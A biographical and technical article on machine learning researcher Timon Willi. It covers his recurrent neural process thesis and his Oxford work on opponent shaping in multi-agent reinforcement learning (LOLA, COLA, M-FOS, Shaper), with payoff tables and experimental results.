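# Timon Willi's career and research, from Swiss machine learning to Oxford and Meta

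## Education, early work in Switzerland and the move to Oxford

Timon Willi is a machine learning researcher best known for his work on opponent shaping, in which a learning agent accounts for how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. He took a master's degree in Lugano, worked there for the AI company NNAISENSE, and did his doctorate at Oxford under Jakob Foerster. He is listed at Meta Superintelligence Labs, an AI division of Meta, on papers from December 2025 and February 2026.

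### Lugano

Willi completed an MSc in Artificial Intelligence at the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI). Jürgen Schmidhuber and Christian Osendorfer supervised his master's thesis, "Recurrent Neural Processes". In 1997, Schmidhuber and Sepp Hochreiter had published the long short-term memory (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps.

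Willi then became a research scientist at NNAISENSE. The Swiss company directory startup.ch lists the firm as founded in September 2014 and describes its business as neural networks for inspecting, modelling and controlling industrial processes, with partners in steel, glass, robotics and renewable energy. In one project with Audi, according to an early investor's announcement, PR Newswire's *Alma Mundi Ventures Invests in AI Startup Nnaisense*, the company trained a network in simulation to park a car from raw camera images, then transferred it to a model car that parked itself on stage at a conference. ACATIS (2025), a Frankfurt asset manager and long-standing partner, announced on 2 October 2025 that it had bought the entire company, four years after Willi began his doctoral research.

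Willi was connected to the Lugano institute IDSIA through his supervisor and his employer. Angelo Dalle Molle, an Italian philanthropist, founded IDSIA in 1988, and since 2000 it has had ties to both USI and SUPSI, the region's university of applied sciences. Schmidhuber was IDSIA's scientific director while also serving as NNAISENSE's president, according to PR Newswire, and the company's other founders had all been researchers at the institute. startup.ch calls the company an "outgrowth" of IDSIA. Willi's degree is a looser link, as USI describes its *Master in Artificial Intelligence* as drawing on the expertise of both IDSIA and the university's informatics faculty. None of this amounts to a post at IDSIA, and Willi's one paper from the period lists him, like its three other authors, at NNAISENSE.

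### The 2019 paper

That paper grew out of the master's thesis. Willi, Masci and colleagues (2019) still call the text "this thesis" in the conclusion of *Recurrent Neural Processes*, and they thank everyone at NNAISENSE for the research environment, so Willi probably did at least part of the thesis work at the company. His co-authors were his two supervisors and Jonathan Masci, one of NNAISENSE's founders.

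The starting point is the problem of predicting a quantity, with a margin of error, from measurements at a few points. Statisticians treat the unknown curve as a draw from a stochastic process, or random function. Each draw is a whole curve, whereas a draw from an ordinary random variable is a single number. The classical tool, the Gaussian process, handles uncertainty well, but its running time grows as (n + m)³ for n measured points and m points to predict. With a thousand of each, that is roughly eight billion operations.

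A neural process does a similar job in time proportional to n + m, or about two thousand units of work in the same example, constants aside. One network reads the measured points, called the context C, and outputs a probability distribution over a latent variable z, a short list of numbers that encodes which curve this is likely to be. A second network takes a value of z and a new position and predicts the measurement there. The full prediction averages over all the values of z that the context leaves plausible:

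P(Y_T | X_T, C) = ∫ P(Y_T | X_T, z) P(z | C) dz

Here X_T stands for the positions to predict and Y_T for the values at those positions. With few context points, many values of z remain plausible, so the predictions vary widely, and they vary less as more points are added.

This scheme does not account for curves whose character changes over time. The simplest fix is to give each time step t its own latent variable z_t and use a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory, to carry information from earlier steps to later ones. Other researchers had already built such a model, and it performed well. Willi and colleagues objected that only the network's memory modelled change over time, while the stochastic process modelled only what happens within a step. Their recurrent neural process adds a second stochastic process that runs over time and governs how the z_t vary.

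The paper's example is ten years of hourly temperature readings, which vary with both the time of day and the season. A model with one latent variable per hour has time steps far too short to represent a season well. The recurrent neural process therefore separates measurement time from latent time and maps between the two, so that one latent step may cover many hours. It can also hold several latent timelines at once, such as one for days and another for seasons. Because the temporal process can answer queries about any moment, the model can use observations from before and after the moment it is predicting. Given steps 1, 7, 18 and 26, for example, it can predict step 13. The paper then sketches hierarchies of such processes and proposes the name "Romanesco Neural Process", after the vegetable with a recursive structure.

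Willi and his co-authors tested a much simpler setup. In principle the model learns the mapping between measured time and latent time, but they did not know what that mapping looked like, so they picked stretches of the series by hand to serve as context. An LSTM encoded each stretch, the model pooled the codes into a distribution over the temporal latent variable, and a second LSTM used a sample from that distribution to predict the next value. Training pushed the model to give high probability to the true values, and penalised it when its distribution over the latent variable changed a lot after it received those values. The experiments therefore provide evidence on whether extra context of this sort improves forecasts, but little evidence for the more attractive claim that the model can discover slow time scales for itself.

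One of the two datasets holds 2,075,259 readings of a single household's electricity use, taken a minute apart. The other has 500 time steps from two electric motors that drive a pulley through a flexible belt, and the task is to predict the belt's speed from the voltages. The table gives squared prediction error, scaled so that a plain LSTM scores 1 and lower is better.

| Model | Electricity | Drives |
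|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best earlier method compared | 0.856 | 0.462 |
| Recurrent neural process | 1.111 | 0.238 |

The new model did 11% worse than the plain LSTM on household electricity, though it still beat three of the five more elaborate methods. The authors thought the added context had misled the decoder, perhaps because they had sampled the stretches carelessly. The model cut the error on the motors by about three quarters against the LSTM and by roughly half against the best earlier method, but this test used only 500 data points and took the competitors' scores from an earlier publication. Its error bars were reasonable on both datasets. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 94.7% of the time for electricity and 87.4% for the motors. The approach seemed promising where data were scarce, which is also where the authors expected neural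 processes to help. Willi gave a talk on the work at a Bayesian deep learning workshop at NeurIPS 2019, one of the field's main conferences.

### Toronto, Oxford and after

The publication list *Timon Willi* has no entries for 2020 or 2021. It resumes in 2022 with an entirely different subject because Willi had begun doctoral work with Jakob Foerster, starting with a spell at the Vector Institute in Toronto and continuing at Oxford. The dates suggest that he followed his supervisor there. Foerster joined Oxford's engineering department in the fall of 2021, according to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* page, and Willi (2026) dates the research in his doctoral thesis, *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, from October 2021 to April 2025.

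Foerster's group is the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR). He was already known for his work in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn in a shared environment. The University of Oxford says his past work explored how AI agents can learn to cooperate, coordinate and communicate with each other and with people. Willi's thesis acknowledgements suggest that his training was demanding. He thanks Foerster for "every question you refused to answer for me" and recalls meetings that "could grow spirited".

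Four collaborators recur in what follows:

- Chris Lu went through the doctorate alongside Willi and is a co-author on ten of the fourteen entries in ML Anthology's *Willi, Timon*, several of them versions of the same paper. He was first author on M-FOS, a method for influencing other learners without seeing inside them. By February 2025 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Jakob Foerster* (2025) was introducing him as a researcher at OpenAI.
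- Alistair Letcher worked on the mathematics of learning in games. He and Johannes Treutlein supplied the final proofs for COLA, the method at the centre of Willi's first paper from Oxford as lead author.
- Johannes Treutlein also shared the lead in writing the COLA paper, and Willi credits him with support in the early days of the doctorate.
- Akbir Khan wrote the first version of Shaper, a simplified successor to M-FOS, and shared the lead on its experiments.

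During his doctorate, Willi also interned with Google DeepMind's team in Montreal, where Pablo Samuel Castro and Karolina Dziugaite hosted him. Both co-authored his papers on mixtures of experts, a way of dividing a network into specialised parts, and those papers make up most of the second half of his thesis.

Willi's thesis, *Intelligent interaction at scale*, is dated 8 March 2026 and names Exeter College, Willi's college at Oxford. The university's archive record lists the same day as the deposit date, so the date marks the filing of the text, eleven months after the research period ended. According to the record, H. Steel and R. Raileanu examined the thesis, and the Department of Engineering Science funded the work through a research studentship.

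By then he was already at Meta. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), dated 30 December 2025, lists him at Meta Superintelligence Labs, as does *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025). His most recent affiliation on record, in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), dated 6 February 2026, is the same. Two of these papers mark authors who did the work at Meta while based elsewhere. Willi's name has no such mark, which suggests he was on staff rather than visiting. Foerster lists a post at Meta's research lab FAIR alongside his Oxford one, but any link to Willi's move is guesswork.

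### The problem he took up

In the 2019 paper, the world changes regardless of what the model predicts, as when winter arrives. At Oxford, Willi turned to settings where the model learns alongside another learner, which changes in response to what the first one does.

The basic tool is reinforcement learning, which means training an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent observes its situation and chooses an action. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards

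r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

When there are several agents, each has its own policy and reward, and the relation between the rewards determines the kind of game. If all the rewards are identical, the agents are a team. If the rewards always add up to zero, as in chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Most situations of interest lie between these extremes and are general-sum games, in which the players' goals partly conflict and partly coincide. For example, drivers at a junction all want to avoid a crash, but each would also like to go first.

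The obvious way to train agents in such a game is to let each one improve its own reward and treat everybody else as part of the scenery. An agent that does so is a naive learner: it ignores the fact that its co-players are learning too. In general-sum games this can go badly, and the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

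| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the co-player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the co-player defects. Defecting is therefore always better by one point, but two players who both defect get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating.

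To see what learning does here, suppose the player cooperates with probability p and the co-player with probability q. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities and collecting terms gives the player's expected payoff:

V₁ = 2q − p − 2

The co-player's expected payoff is V₂ = 2p − q − 2, which is V₁ with p and q swapped. A player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two points. A naive learner controls only its own probability of cooperating, and the slope of V₁ with respect to p is −1 everywhere, so it always learns to cooperate less.

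If both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, each expects a payoff of −1.5. Each learning step lowers both probabilities by 0.1. After one step, both probabilities are 0.4 and each player expects −1.6, because its own adjustment raised its payoff by 0.1 while the other player's lowered it by 0.2. After four more steps, both probabilities are zero and each player expects −2. Every step was an improvement by the only measure a naive learner uses, but both players end up worse off than when they started.

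Repeating the game should encourage cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), a policy can respond to earlier rounds, so a player can adopt tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, permanent cooperation earns −1 every round, worth −1/(1 − γ) in total. Permanent defection earns 0 once and −2 in every later round, worth −2γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation earns more whenever γ is above one half, so a naive learner facing a committed tit-for-tat player then has good reason to cooperate.

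Untrained agents don't start out playing tit-for-tat. They choose more or less at random, whatever happened the round before. Defecting therefore gains an agent a point per round and brings no retaliation, so both agents can drift into defecting before either has given the other a reason to stop. They then keep defecting, because cooperating with a co-player that always defects only lowers an agent's score for the round from −2 to −3.

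A naive learner ignores how its own behaviour affects the co-player, in effect setting dq/dp to zero in the payoff formula. If the co-player changed q in response to p, the slope would be 2(dq/dp) − 1, and cooperating more would raise the player's payoff whenever each extra unit of cooperation brought back more than half a unit. Setting dq/dp to zero is correct in a single round, because the co-player's learning step is the same whatever p is, but it is wrong in the repeated game, where a policy that rewards cooperation and punishes defection changes the direction of the co-player's learning.

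Foerster and his colleagues had used this observation in 2018, before Willi arrived, to develop Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A LOLA agent predicts its co-player's next learning step and takes it into account when choosing its own update. In the IPD, LOLA agents learned to cooperate using strategies resembling tit-for-tat. But each agent assumes its co-player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other. Willi worked on this problem with Letcher, Treutlein and Foerster.

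## Making agents' assumptions about each other consistent

### How LOLA looks ahead

A LOLA agent works with a loss, which is its reward with the sign flipped, so lower is better. Write θ1 and θ2 for the two agents' parameters, the numbers that fix their policies, and L1(θ1, θ2) and L2(θ1, θ2) for their losses. A naive learner simply steps downhill on its own loss. Agent 1 under LOLA does more:

1. It predicts the co-player's next learning step, assuming that the co-player is a naive learner: Δθ2 = −α∇2L2. Here ∇2L2 is the slope of the co-player's loss in the co-player's own parameters, and α, the look-ahead rate, is the learning speed that agent 1 attributes to it.
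2. It evaluates its own loss at the point the co-player is about to reach, L1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2).
3. It moves θ1 downhill on that loss. Because Δθ2 depends on θ1, the slope includes the effect of agent 1's parameters on what the co-player learns.

The shaping happens in step 3. An older method, LookAhead, uses the same prediction but treats Δθ2 as fixed, so the agent anticipates the co-player's update without trying to influence it.

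In the 2017 preprint of their 2018 conference paper, *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues trained 50 pairs of naive learners and 50 pairs of LOLA agents on the IPD. Naive pairs averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 that agents get when both always defect. LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for naive pairs. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent facing a naive learner scored −1.28, and the naive learner scored −1.54. Either agent therefore gained by switching to LOLA, whichever method the other used.

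When both use LOLA, each is wrong about the other, but in the IPD this did no obvious harm.

### The tandem game

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, built a game in which LOLA does go wrong. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite ways and pedal with forces x and y. Their losses are

L1 = (x + y)² − 2x
L2 = (x + y)² − 2y

The squared term penalises forces that fail to cancel, and the last term reflects that each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The slope of L1 in x is 2(x + y) − 2, and L2 has the same slope in y. Naive learners therefore settle where x + y = 1. Their losses then add to zero, and if they pedal equally hard, each rider's loss is 0.

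If both riders use LOLA with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will change y by 0.2 − 0.2(x + y), which would bring the total force to 0.8(x + y) + 0.2. Rider 1's predicted loss is therefore (0.8(x + y) + 0.2)² − 2x, with slope 1.6(0.8(x + y) + 0.2) − 2. At the naive resting point this slope is −0.4, so rider 1 keeps pushing. It expects rider 2 to take back a fifth of any force it adds, so it underestimates the penalty for pushing. Rider 2 makes the same calculation, and they come to rest at x + y = 1.3125. In the symmetric case, each loses 1.3125² − 1.3125, or about 0.41.

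These figures are for "exact" LOLA. The original version uses a linear approximation of the predicted loss and does slightly worse, settling at x + y = 4/3 with an average loss of 4/9. Letcher and colleagues, who called this behaviour "arrogant", found the same average loss across 300 training runs.

The points where x + y = 1 are stable fixed points, which are roughly a game's equivalent of minima in ordinary optimisation. Naive learners that reach one stay there, but LOLA agents move away to a point that is worse for both. In a 2018 master's thesis, Letcher had suggested that LOLA's false assumption about the co-player might be the cause. The 2018 paper's remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), weakens the shaping term near fixed points. SOS brought the tandem losses back to 0 but did not correct the false assumption.

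### Defining consistency

In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) addressed the inconsistency in agents' assumptions about each other. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and forms the third chapter of Willi's thesis.

An obvious repair is second-order LOLA, which assumes that the co-player uses ordinary LOLA. That assumption fails in turn if the co-player is second-order too. Foerster and colleagues had already tried it on the IPD and found no gain: against a LOLA agent, the second-order agent got −1.17, where plain LOLA got −1.04. The COLA paper asks what happens if the orders go on forever. Each agent's step at one order uses the co-player's step at the order below:

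h1ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇1 L1(θ1, θ2 + h2ⁿ)

and likewise for agent 2. Order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is LOLA. For the tandem game at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the recursion gives these resting points:

| Order | Assumed co-player | x + y at rest | Loss for each, if symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One that stands still | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | Naive learner | 1.313 | 0.41 |
| 2 | LOLA agent | 1.122 | 0.14 |
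| 3 | Second-order agent | 1.190 | 0.23 |
| Limit | An agent like itself | 1.171 | 0.20 |

In the limit, each agent is right about the other. The paper turns this into a definition. Two update rules f1 and f2 are consistent if, for all values of θ1 and θ2,

f1(θ1, θ2) = −α∇1 L1(θ1, θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2))
f2(θ1, θ2) = −α∇2 L2(θ1 + f1(θ1, θ2), θ2)

Each agent's step is then the correct LOLA-style response to the step its co-player actually takes. Willi and colleagues proved that the infinite-order limit is consistent if the steps and their slopes both converge.

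Higher-order updates may not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, each agent's step at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), which grows without bound as n increases. The recursion for this game implies that higher orders are eventually more accurate when the rate is below 3/8 and generally fail to converge when it is above 3/8. High orders also require high-order derivatives, which take a lot of computation.

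### A shortcut that failed

*Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) seemed to offer a formula that would avoid the recursion. In its method, both agents jump to the equilibrium of a simplified local version of the game. The formula for that jump expands into a series, which Schäfer and Anandkumar interpreted as "what I think that they think that I think". They wrote that the series would recover higher-order LOLA. If so, the full method would give the infinite-order limit of LOLA in closed form.

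Willi and colleagues proved that the series expansion of competitive gradient descent does not recover higher-order LOLA. The terms of the series match higher-order LookAhead, in which each agent anticipates the other's step but ignores its own influence on that step. Their counterexample is the tandem game, where competitive gradient descent converges to points with x + y = 1, at which a LOLA agent would keep updating. The difference also matters in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where competitive gradient descent led to mutual defection even at a high look-ahead rate.

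### Training networks to agree

Consistent LOLA (COLA) looks for the two update rules directly. A neural network stands in for each rule: it takes both agents' parameters as input and outputs a parameter change. Training draws random parameter pairs and measures how far the networks are from satisfying the definition. For agent 1 the gap is

‖f1 + α∇1 L1(θ1, θ2 + f2)‖

and agent 2 has a matching term. Gradient descent on the networks' weights shrinks the average gap. Once it stops falling, the experimenters use the finished networks to train a pair of policies in the game. The method never needs more than second derivatives. The networks were tiny, with one layer of eight units for games like the tandem and three layers of sixteen for the rest.

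The table compares the remaining inconsistency at selected look-ahead rates. Lower figures are better, and they are comparable only within a row. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| Game | Rate | LOLA | Highest order in the comparison | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
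| Tandem | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 (6th) | below 10⁻¹² |
| Tandem | 1 | 128 | 131,072 (6th) | below 10⁻¹² |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 (4th) | 0.002 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2,429 | 46,637 (4th) | 0.01 |
| IPD | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.00000009 (4th) | 0.16 |

In the small games, COLA clearly succeeded at high rates, at which the recursion diverges. The IPD is harder because each policy has five parameters: the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At the low rate, COLA's networks were about 80 times less consistent than plain LOLA. At a rate of 1, their consistency error was 1.06, far lower than fourth-order LOLA's 381, but they were still well short of consistent.

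The look-ahead rate also affected what the agents learned. At low rates, agents trained with every method defected in the IPD. At high rates, COLA's agents came close to the best total payoff. Willi and his co-authors liken these agents' policies to a noisier tit-for-tat in the results section, but state in the introduction that COLA does not find tit-for-tat. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Only COLA reliably reached the even split at a high rate, while all the methods settled on the uneven one at low rates. In chicken at high rates, agents trained with original LOLA and SOS crashed, while those trained with COLA, exact LOLA and competitive gradient descent swerved.

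The paper proves that consistent agents are more stable in one game, with losses xy and −xy and its equilibrium at zero. Above a rate of 1, LOLA and SOS move ever further from the equilibrium, while consistent agents with linear update rules approach it at any rate. At a rate of 2, each step multiplies LOLA's distance from equilibrium by about 7.3 and cuts the consistent agents' distance to a quarter. This is strong evidence for that game, but it is purely competitive, and LOLA's appeal is in games where the players' interests partly align.

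### Whether consistency was the cure

Consistency does not guarantee that agents preserve stable fixed points. In the tandem game at a rate of 1, one consistent pair of rules is f1 = f2 = −2(x + y + 1). At any of the game's stable fixed points, both agents take a step of −4 and so move away immediately. Willi and colleagues also proved that, at any rate, no consistent pair of linear rules in this game preserves more than one of the infinitely many fixed points. COLA's trained agents did not reach the fixed points either.

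The result refutes the hypothesis that LOLA loses fixed points because its assumption is inconsistent. Letcher, who had proposed the hypothesis, helped refute it. Inconsistency may still make outcomes worse. At a rate of 0.1, consistent riders lose 0.20 each, about half of what LOLA riders lose. But second-order riders lose only 0.14, even though their assumptions about each other are still wrong, so more accurate assumptions don't always lead to better outcomes. Reliable convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. At a rate of 1, the stable consistent solution takes the riders to x + y = 2, where each loses 2 in the symmetric case.

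Letcher and colleagues had pointed to another cause in 2018. The agents move at the same time, so the co-player cannot react to a change in θ1 until the next step, but LOLA and COLA both assume it reacts immediately. Even when the riders' assumptions are consistent and they predict each other's steps correctly, they still push too hard because each expects the other to yield.

### Who did what, and the limits

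Willi, Letcher and Treutlein share first authorship. According to Willi, he and Foerster developed the core idea together. Willi also helped devise the measure of consistency, wrote the implementation, and designed and ran the experiments. He drafted the proof that higher-order LOLA can diverge in the tandem game, and Letcher and Treutlein wrote the final version.

In his thesis, Willi acknowledges that COLA is far from practical use. He and his co-authors tested it only on small games, and second derivatives require a great deal of computation for large policy networks. There can be several consistent solutions, and there is no known way to select a good one, although in practice separate training runs found similar ones. He leaves open what would make shaping stable. Nobody had combined COLA with the standard methods of deep reinforcement learning, and he suggests following *Proximal Learning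 With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which did this for LOLA.

COLA also needs the co-player's loss function, parameters and gradients, which a rival is unlikely to reveal. For LOLA, Foerster and colleagues partly avoided this problem by having agents estimate each other's parameters from behaviour. In a game where cooperating means collecting coins of one's own colour, the share of such coins was around 60% with estimated parameters, down from around 80% with full access. Later work, including *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024), has often still assumed such access.

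### When both agents try to lead

Willi returned to the subject of arrogance as third author of *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint led by Oxford computer scientist Jake Levi. It starts from the Stackelberg strategy in economics, the best choice for a leader whose co-player will see the choice and respond in its own best interest. If the co-player instead takes a single naive learning step, and the leader also takes one step, the result is exact LOLA. A LOLA agent is therefore an approximate leader, so a game between two LOLA agents has two leaders and no follower.

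In chicken, this can make both players crash. A leader drives straight because it expects the other to swerve, which would earn it +1. If both drive straight, each gets −100. The preprint calls this the "Chicken Catastrophe" and uses the term "non-coincidental games" for all games in which two Stackelberg strategies fail to form an equilibrium. Exact LOLA agents crashed in the preprint's experiments, although they had swerved in the COLA paper. The preprint used a look-ahead rate of 25, far above the earlier rates, so the outcome probably depends on the settings.

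The proposed remedy keeps the assumption that the co-player will respond selfishly but changes what the leader maximises. An egalitarian leader maximises the lower of the two rewards, and a fairness-seeking leader minimises the difference between them. When both agents choose in this way, the preprint calls the outcome a welfare equilibrium. The tandem game, with forces limited to between −2 and 3, shows why a selfish agent might agree to this:

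| | Co-player selfish | Co-player egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent selfish** | −30, −30 | −6.24, −11.24 |
| **Agent egalitarian** | −11.24, −6.24 | 0, 0 |

Each cell gives the agent's reward first. Two selfish leaders both pedal at full force, because each expects the other to cancel it out. The egalitarian aim earns an agent more whatever the co-player does, so here even a purely self-interested agent should adopt it. But no single aim works in every game. In one standard game, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The egalitarian aim gives the players no way to choose between the concerts, while the fairness aim leads both to the same compromise.

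Levi and colleagues therefore developed Welfare Function Search, an algorithm that lets the agent learn which aim to pursue. The agent tries the selfish, egalitarian and fairness aims over many episodes and increasingly picks those that have earned it the most reward. In chicken, an agent that combined the search with exact LOLA became selfish against a naive learner and earned as much as exact LOLA alone. Against a copy of itself, it dropped the selfish aim and avoided the crash. The algorithm still needs a short list of aims written in advance, and the agent must know its co-player's rewards to pursue the egalitarian or fairness aim.

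## Influencing other learners without seeing inside them

LOLA and COLA both need the co-player's loss function and parameters, and both look only one learning step ahead. Willi was meanwhile working with Chris Lu on M-FOS, a method without either restriction. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presented it at ICML, where COLA also appeared. "Model-free" means that the agent has no formula for how its co-player learns and has to find out by trial and error.

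### A game made of episodes

M-FOS treats the whole course of the co-player's learning as one long game, called the meta-game. A single move in it is an entire episode of the ordinary game, and its state consists of all the players' current policies. Each move has three parts:

1. The M-FOS agent takes in the players' latest policies and chooses its own policy for the next episode.
2. The players play the episode, and the agent collects its reward.
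3. The co-player takes a learning step by its own rule, whatever that is.

A neural network, the meta-policy, makes the choice in step 1. After 100 episodes the players start afresh, and training adjusts the meta-policy to raise the total

J = R1(θ1¹, θ2¹) + R1(θ1², θ2²) + … + R1(θ1¹⁰⁰, θ2¹⁰⁰)

Here R1 is the agent's reward for one episode, θ1 and θ2 are the two policies, and the superscripts number the episodes. Each θ2 depends on what the agent played earlier, so the agent can get more total reward by giving some up in the first few episodes if that teaches the co-player a habit that benefits the agent later. LOLA would have to differentiate through a hundred learning steps to account for this, while M-FOS only has to try different meta-policies and compare their total rewards.

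In small games like the IPD, the agent sees the co-player's current policy, which consists of five probabilities, but never its learning rule or rewards. In the one larger game that Lu and colleagues tried, the agent saw only a record of past play.

### Extortion and reciprocity

The table gives average rewards per round in the IPD, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1 and mutual defection −2. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy and then proceeds as a naive learner.

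| Co-player | M-FOS | Co-player's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-MAML | −0.67 | −1.86 |
| Another M-FOS agent | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner and LOLA both scored below −2, which they could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between defecting outright and a milder policy that still rewarded some cooperation. The naive learner kept adjusting to the policy it had just faced, so its response always came after M-FOS had switched.

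In a further test, Lu and colleagues removed that delay by letting the co-player see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand steps of calculation to find the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion, a family of strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but keeps most of the gain. If the co-player always cooperates and the extortioner cooperates in 71% of rounds, the extortioner averages −0.71 and the co-player −1.58. Compared with mutual defection, the extortioner gains 1.29 and the co-player 0.42, a ratio of about three to one.

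The result against LOLA depended on how the experimenters trained the meta-policy. They tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many random variations. For each pairing, they reported the better score. The genetic algorithm found the exploitative policy in the table. With PPO, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA scored −1.02, which is ordinary cooperation.

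Two M-FOS agents cooperated, using policies close to tit-for-tat. Training two such agents together from scratch is unstable, so each first faced only naive learners, then met the other M-FOS agent increasingly often. The cooperative score is evidence for M-FOS with this training schedule, but little evidence of how M-FOS agents would behave without it.

M-FOS also lost to LOLA in the game of chicken, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. LOLA drives straight after its first update, before M-FOS has had time to influence it. Once M-FOS could also learn its opening policy, it scored 0.5 and LOLA scored −1.5.

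### One network with two kinds of memory

A meta-policy can easily output five probabilities, but outputting every weight of a large network is impractical, so Lu and colleagues used two policies for bigger games. One processed the play from the last episode and produced a short list of numbers, which the other took as an extra input when playing the game.

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) examined the purpose of the two policies and concluded that one was enough. Akbir Khan, Willi and Newton Kwan contributed equally to the paper, which appeared at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. According to Willi, he helped develop the concept, implemented the architecture, and designed and ran the grid-world experiments, while Kwan shared the lead on the writing, the experiments and developing the grid worlds.

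The paper distinguishes two kinds of memory. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and an agent needs it to play anything like tit-for-tat. Context is what has happened across episodes, which shows how the co-player is changing. M-FOS split the two between its policies. The paper's new method, Shaper, keeps both in one recurrent network, which carries its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only at the end of a trial, a full series of episodes against a fresh co-player. The co-player learns after every episode, while Shaper's weights stay fixed until the trial is over. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) later applied this arrangement to language models.

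Shaper learns by evolution strategies, a method that makes many slightly altered copies of the network, runs trials with them, and moves the weights towards the copies that received the most reward. The method needs no derivatives through the co-player's learning, and it worked better than PPO on long trials.

Two tests separated the effects of the two kinds of memory. In the first, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes of the IPD, so the best response was then to exploit its frozen policy. Shaper adapted and averaged −0.8, while a version without context averaged −1.25. The second test used matching pennies. When episodes lasted two rounds, Shaper won 0.5 per round and the version without context won nothing. When they lasted 100 rounds, both versions won 0.5 per round, because a long episode gives enough history to infer the co-player's policy without context.

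In the ordinary IPD with a fixed number of rounds, Shaper averaged −0.1 and its co-player, a naive learner, averaged −2.8. M-FOS got −0.6 and its co-player got −2.3. Shaper was more effective at shaping its co-player in this game, which meant that the co-player did worse.

### Shaping in grid worlds

Cooperating takes a single action in the IPD but many steps in the "in the Matrix" games, which come from a DeepMind line of work. Two agents with a limited view walk around a grid and collect Cooperate and Defect coins. An agent holding one Cooperate and three Defect coins will cooperate with probability 25%. Once both hold at least one coin, either can fire a beam at the other, and both receive payoffs from the underlying game based on their coins. They then freeze for five steps, see each other's coins, and start again from new positions.

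The experiments also used the CoinGame, an older test on a three-by-three grid. An agent gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the co-player's colour, the co-player loses 2 points. The table gives average rewards per episode, first for the agent under test and then for a naive learner. In matching pennies, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a single figure is enough.

| Agent | IPD in the Matrix | CoinGame | Matching pennies in the Matrix |
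|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 22.44, 21.49 | 4.63, −3.35 | 0.14 |
| M-FOS, evolution strategies | 15.49, 23.88 | 3.13, 2.27 | 0.11 |
| M-FOS, PPO | 7.42, 7.28 | 0.94, −0.23 | 0.04 |
| Good Shepherd, a similar method without memory | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.44, −4.17 | 0.00 |
| Naive learner trained beforehand | 6.33, 6.96 | 0.70, −0.30 | −0.17 |
| Naive learner starting at the same time | 5.56, 5.56 | 0.47, 0.26 | −0.10 |

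In the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper and its co-player each earned about four times as much as two independent naive learners. The co-player earned slightly more with M-FOS than with Shaper, but M-FOS earned much less, so Shaper had the highest total and the most even split of the three strongest methods. The gains lasted when Khan and colleagues let the co-player keep adapting for 1,000 episodes, with rewards of 21.94 and 22.40.

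Shaper achieved this rather forcefully, by picking up almost every coin on the grid during the first 20 episodes, especially the Defect coins, and leaving the co-player little except Cooperate coins. The co-player therefore earned its first rewards while holding a cooperative mix, and it learned to collect that mix. By the end, about 60% of the co-player's coins were Cooperate coins, compared with about 40% of Shaper's and about 10% for independent learners.

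In the CoinGame, Shaper first taught its co-player to prefer coins of the co-player's own colour. It then took some of those coins too, but left enough to keep the co-player from defecting.

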